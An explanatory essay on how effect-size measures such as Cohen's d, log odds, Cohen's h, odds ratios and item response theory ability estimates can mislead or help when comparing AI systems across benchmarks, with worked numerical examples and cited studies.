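The second improvement is arguably larger, because it removes four fifths of the errors while the first removes only 16%. But d doesn't measure the share of errors removed. A rise from 2% to 10% also has a d of 0.34, yet removes only 8% of the errors. A company that pays a fixed amount to repair each wrong answer would save the same amount in all three cases.

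d can also make an improvement look smaller near the ceiling. Suppose a new training method multiplies the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) by 1.65 on every benchmark. A system at 50% would rise to 62%, with a d of 0.25, while a system at 90% would rise to 93.7%, with a d of 0.13. So whether d exaggerates or understates gains near the ceiling depends on what counts as an equal improvement.

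Limited evidence suggests that gaps between systems carry over from one benchmark to another better in log odds than in raw points. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems that had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps were about 1.31 times as large on MMLU-Pro in raw points, but 0.98 times as large in log odds.

This is a reason to prefer log odds to d as well as to raw points. For small gaps, d is roughly the raw gap divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average score, while the difference in log odds is roughly the raw gap divided by p(1 − p). Standardising therefore makes only part of the adjustment that converting to log odds makes.

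The evidence is weak, though. With six systems, the 95% interval for the 0.98 estimate runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options. Costa estimates that it would take about 23 systems to reliably detect a 10% departure from equal gaps.

### The range of difficulty

A different mix of questions can change d even if the systems and their answers stay the same. Suppose systems K and L earn partial credit on 100 easy, 200 medium and 100 hard questions. K averages 0.90 on the easy questions, 0.60 on the medium and 0.30 on the hard. L averages 0.82, 0.52 and 0.22, so K leads by 0.08 at every level.

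Within each group, each system's marks have a variance of 0.04. Differences in difficulty add 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.045, because half the questions belong to groups whose averages are 0.30 above or below the system's overall mean. The total variance is 0.085, so the SD is 0.29 and d is 0.27.

| Version of the benchmark | Questions | Raw gap | SD | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 8 points | 0.29 | 0.27 |
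| Without the easy and hard questions | 200 | 8 points | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| With two near-copies of each medium question | 800 | 8 points | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| With two near-copies of each easy and hard question | 800 | 8 points | 0.33 | 0.24 |

These figures assume that K and L earn the same mark on a near-copy as on the original question.

With right-or-wrong marks, removing questions can change the raw gap too. Systems H and J scored 74% and 66% on 400 questions. Both were right on 236 questions and both were wrong on 76. If the benchmark's makers drop 136 of the questions that both got right and 64 of those that both got wrong, H scores 80% and J scores 64%. The gap doubles to 16 points and d doubles to 0.36, although the number of questions that only one system got right is still 60 for H and 28 for J.

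### Ceilings, floors and scoring rules

A benchmark has a ceiling when better answers can't earn a higher mark. Suppose the quality of B's answers is spread evenly from 40 to 120 on some scale and A's from 60 to 140, but the highest possible mark is 100. The ceiling reduces A's lead from 20 points to 12.5 and the SD from 23 to 17, so d falls from 0.87 to 0.75. If both systems earned full marks on everything, the gap and the SD would be zero and d would be undefined. Floors cause similar problems, because two systems that fail nearly every task get similar scores even if one comes much closer to succeeding.

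The same d can describe different kinds of improvement. On some benchmarks, scores have two peaks because most attempts either nearly fail or nearly succeed. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on 65% of tasks and 0.1 on the rest, while another scores 0.9 on 55% and 0.1 on the rest. The gap between their means is 0.08 and the SD is 0.39, so d is about 0.2. This gap could come from one task in ten changing from near-failure to near-success. On a benchmark with a single peak and an SD of 0.20, d would also be 0.2 if every answer improved by 0.04.

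The scoring rule can reverse the sign of d. Suppose M and N each write programs for 100 tasks, and the benchmark runs ten tests on each program. M passes all ten tests on 60 tasks and five tests on the other 40. N passes all ten on 20 tasks and nine on the other 80.

| Scoring rule | M | N | Leader | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 80% | 92% | N | 0.68 |
| Full marks only for passing all ten | 60% | 20% | M | 0.89 |

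d may change when the second rule replaces the first, because the switch does more than shift or rescale all the scores by a constant. A user who can fix a small bug may prefer N, while one who needs programs that work immediately may prefer M.

### Averaging d over several benchmarks

Dividing each gap by its own SD before averaging gives more weight to benchmarks with a narrow spread. Suppose system A scores 55% and system B scores 50% on one benchmark, while A scores 94% and B scores 97% on another. A's average lead is 1 percentage point. In standardised units, A leads by 0.10 on the first benchmark and trails by 0.15 on the second, so it trails by about 0.02 on average.

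The order changes because a point on the second benchmark counts about 2.4 times as much as a point on the first. The spread of marks can be narrow for reasons that don't make a benchmark more important, such as scores near a ceiling, similar questions or marks that each average many runs.

When raw points are averaged, benchmarks with large gaps dominate the result. Overlapping benchmarks distort averages of both raw and standardised gaps. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) warns that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. An average that includes three versions of the same test counts it three times. It is better to choose the weights deliberately, for example by how often users will need each skill, and to publish the separate results too.

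### A study of data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data influences how someone builds or selects a model, which makes its test score too high. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 29 experiments across 2,047 datasets to measure how much various kinds of leakage raise scores. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

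Each dataset supplied one observation for d_z.

| Kind of leakage | Average rise in AUC | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores | 0.040 | 0.93 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 | 0.89 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | 0.46 |
| Replacing categories with averages that include the test answers | 0.021 | 0.46 |
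| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | 0.013 | 0.27 |

An effect size of 0.93 is large by Cohen's labels, but it corresponds to a difference of only 0.04 in AUC. Roth says the importance of this gap depends on the decision. In a prediction contest, a rise of 0.04 could decide the winner. In medical screening, it could lead a hospital to use a model that doesn't really meet the required standard.

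Using test data to decide when to stop training and leaking answers through categories have the same d_z, although the second raises AUC by more than twice as much. Dividing each rise by its d_z gives an SD across datasets of 0.017 for the first and 0.046 for the second. The category experiment used only the 1,208 datasets that contained categories. Roth warns against comparing d_z between experiments on different sets of datasets, because the SD depends on which datasets are included.

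Ranking by d_z can also differ from ranking by AUC gain when the datasets are the same. Choosing an algorithm by its test score raised AUC more than using test data to decide when to stop training, but it had a lower d_z because its effect varied more. The AUC column shows which mistake raises scores most.

Even so, the raw increases also depend on the datasets. When Roth took smaller samples from 239 larger datasets, picking the best configuration raised AUC by 0.115 with 50 rows and by 0.048 with 1,000 rows. A collection of small datasets would therefore make this mistake look more serious in raw units too.

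### Lessons from education and psychology

Education researchers have compared standardised effects on a much larger scale. The UK's Education Endowment Foundation combines them into a ranking of teaching methods, and a survey found that nearly two thirds of school leaders used its guide. Simpson argues in *The misdirection of public policy* that such rankings show where researchers can design sensitive experiments, not which methods work best.

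He illustrates this with farmers testing fertiliser on beans. One farmer compares a fertiliser with no treatment and gets beans of 11 cm instead of 10 cm. The SD is 1 cm, so d is 1. Another compares a fertiliser with manure, which produces beans of 10.5 cm. His beans also reach 11 cm with the fertiliser, but his d is only 0.5. In the same way, a new AI training method will look better against a weak baseline than against a strong one, in raw points as well as in d.

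Other choices mainly affect the SD. A farmer who selects only similar plants gets a larger d from the same fertiliser. Simpson simulated this effect in a school year group divided into four classes by ability. The teaching raised every pupil's score by the same amount, but d was 0.5 for the whole year group and about 0.65 to 0.7 within a single class.

Measuring ten beans per plant instead of five can raise d by up to 40%, because each plant's average becomes more precise. Lengthening a school test has a similar effect.

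The choice of test also affects d. Simpson cites a review of critical thinking lessons in which the average d was 0.24 on standard tests and 0.53 on other tests, which researchers had often designed themselves. A developer could similarly get a larger d by testing a system on a benchmark designed around its strengths.

Simpson's most important point is that these differences don't average out over many studies. It is easy to study feedback with a selected group of pupils and a narrow test, but hard to study a longer school day that way, so feedback will tend to look more effective. In *Princesses are bigger than Elephants*, Simpson calls it a category error to treat d as a measure of the teaching method, because the method is only one of the things that determine d.

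*Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) makes a similar case in psychology. In one of its examples, older adults were slowed by 86 milliseconds in a listening task and younger adults by 53 milliseconds. The older adults' times varied more, so their d was 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the younger adults. The researchers who reported these figures argued that standardising had helped create a mistaken belief about ageing.

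Unreliable measurement also lowers d. If marking errors account for part of the variance,

observed d = d without marking errors × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variance that doesn't come from errors. With a reliability of 0.64, a d of 0.25 would fall to 0.20. Two benchmarks could therefore show different values of d only because one has a less consistent judge.

Researchers can correct for reliability and a restricted range, but Baguley says that few do and that the corrections are easy to get wrong. He recommends reporting the raw difference with a confidence interval, and enough information for others to calculate d.

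### When standardising helps

The case for standardising is strongest when the original units are arbitrary. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, argues that raw differences may be enough for familiar measures such as weight or IQ, but many psychologists use measures specific to one study. Coe (2002) defends effect sizes in education because they lead researchers to ask how well a method works in different contexts, not only whether it works.

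Baguley accepts standardised effects for comparing similar outcomes in different units. The American Psychological Association also allows them, but usually prefers raw units that have a practical meaning, such as cigarettes smoked per day (quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*).

Suppose two laboratories rate the same 500 answers, one from 1 to 5 and the other from 0 to 100. Nobody knows how many points on one scale equal a point on the other. Dividing each gap by the SD of that laboratory's ratings is reasonable here because both SDs are calculated from ratings of the same answers. The answers act as a shared reference population, as a national sample does for IQ scores.

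A comparison of d across two benchmarks is sound if:

- both calculations use the same unit of observation, the same kind of SD and the same number of runs;
- the questions cover a similar range of difficulty, or both gaps are divided by SDs from one reference population;
- the scoring rules are equivalent, with no serious ceiling or floor;
- the marking is about equally reliable;
- both gaps involve the same systems, or at least the same baseline.

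Two random halves of one large benchmark meet all these conditions, but two separately designed benchmarks rarely do, even when they have similar names. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on English questions from MMLU-Pro and on questions in Indian languages from IndicMMLU-Pro. Average accuracy was 62% in English and 48% in the Indian languages. The researchers do not attribute the gap to language alone, because the two sets may differ in subjects, difficulty and translation. They say isolating the effect of language would require matched translations of the same questions.

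### Alternatives on the same numbers

The table applies seven measures to the two 8-point gaps. The last column gives the assumption behind treating equal values as equally large gaps.

| Measure | 50% to 58% | 90% to 98% | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 8 points | 8 points | An extra right answer is worth the same everywhere |
| Gap divided by the scale's range | 8% | 8% | The ends of each scale have the same meaning |
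| Cliff's delta | 0.08 | 0.08 | Only the order of the marks matters |
| Cohen's d | 0.16 | 0.34 | An SD is worth the same everywhere |
| Cohen's h | 0.16 | 0.36 | Gaps that are equally easy to detect are equally large |
| Odds ratio | 1.4 | 5.4 | Multiplying the odds by the same number is an equal gain |
| Difference in estimated ability | 0.32 | 1.69 | Questions follow a particular curve and, for these figures, are equally hard |

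Dividing a gap by the scale's range is useful for ratings. A half-point gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12.5% of the range, whatever the SD. Baguley mentions this method as a possible alternative to standardising when the scales differ. It works badly if raters use the whole of one scale but only the middle of another.

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random mark from one system is higher than a random mark from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. With right-or-wrong marks, it equals the raw gap. With partial credit, it has the advantage of staying the same under any rescaling that keeps the marks in the same order and creates no new ties. However, it does not measure how far apart the marks are. In the programming example, it is 0.08 in M's favour under the partial-credit rule, even though N's average is 12 points higher.

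Cohen's h is designed for percentages:

h = 2 × arcsin √p_A − 2 × arcsin √p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the two shares of right answers and the angles are in radians. Its SE is about √(1/n_A + 1/n_B) whatever the scores, so equal values of h are about equally easy to detect with the same number of questions.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, use h to measure how much a model's accuracy changes when someone rewords a question. The usual measure, the percentage drop in performance, isn't symmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. With h, the two changes are −1.57 and 1.57.

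*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), which compared two groups of students on 30 physics questions, says that d overestimates differences compared with h. This is true of wide gaps, such as 10% to 90%, where d is 2.7 and h is 1.9. But h is slightly larger than d for the rise from 90% to 98%, so neither measure always gives the smaller value.

The odds ratio divides one system's odds of a right answer by the other's. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, list it among the standard measures for yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, and Baguley suggests that psychologists use it more. It allows for the fact that high scores are harder to improve, and Costa's small comparison suggests that it may carry over between related benchmarks. But readers can easily misread an odds ratio of 5.4 as meaning 5.4 times as many right answers,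 and the ratio is infinite if one system makes no mistakes.

The odds ratio has slightly better support than d for comparing right-or-wrong benchmarks with different average scores, but it should appear next to the two systems' percentage scores.

### Ability estimates from item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of each system and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version,

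chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty))).

A system has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The parameter a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If every question has a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, the difference in ability between two systems is the logarithm of their odds ratio, as in the last row of the table.

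Two systems can have almost the same score and quite different estimated abilities. One example comes from Vidal's (2026) conference talk, *Stop Evaluating Models Like It's the 50s*, which used benchmark data from Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.1 got 245 of 337 questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 247. The raw gap is 0.6 percentage points and d is 0.01, but Vidal estimates that Gemini 3 Pro is almost one SD ahead in ability.

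The d of 0.01 uses the SD of marks across questions, while Vidal's figure uses the SD of abilities across models, so d needn't have been almost 1.

The two methods also weight the questions differently. In the simpler Rasch model, every question has the same discrimination, and the Stanford AIMS Lab explains in its textbook that this justifies using total scores. Under that model, two more right answers would make little difference to the estimated ability. In the two-parameter model, the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the questions a system gets right.

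Suppose 100 of the 337 questions have a discrimination of 2 and the other 237 have a discrimination of 0.5. One system answers 60 of the first group and 185 of the second correctly, for a total of 245. Another answers 85 and 162 correctly, for a total of 247. Weighted by discrimination, their scores are 212.5 and 251 out of 318.5, or 67% and 79%.

Vidal attributes the ability gap to Gemini 3 Pro correctly answering harder questions. Under the two-parameter model he describes, difficulty alone can't produce such a gap when both systems attempt the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro must have correctly answered questions with higher discrimination, which may also have been harder.

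The weighting can also help find faulty questions. Stronger models tend to get questions with negative discrimination wrong, often because the answer key is faulty. Vidal found one such question that asked for the number of passengers on board. Its official answer, 583, was the number of people killed, including crew.

Ability estimates need a lot of data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

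Analysts also need some shared questions or shared systems to compare systems that answered different questions. Shared questions work only if they are equally difficult for everyone, and even direct translation may change a question's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with the English originals. After adjusting for overall differences between languages, it found significant shifts in difficulty for an average of 48% of questions on MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, and 32% on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was large enough to change a system's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points.
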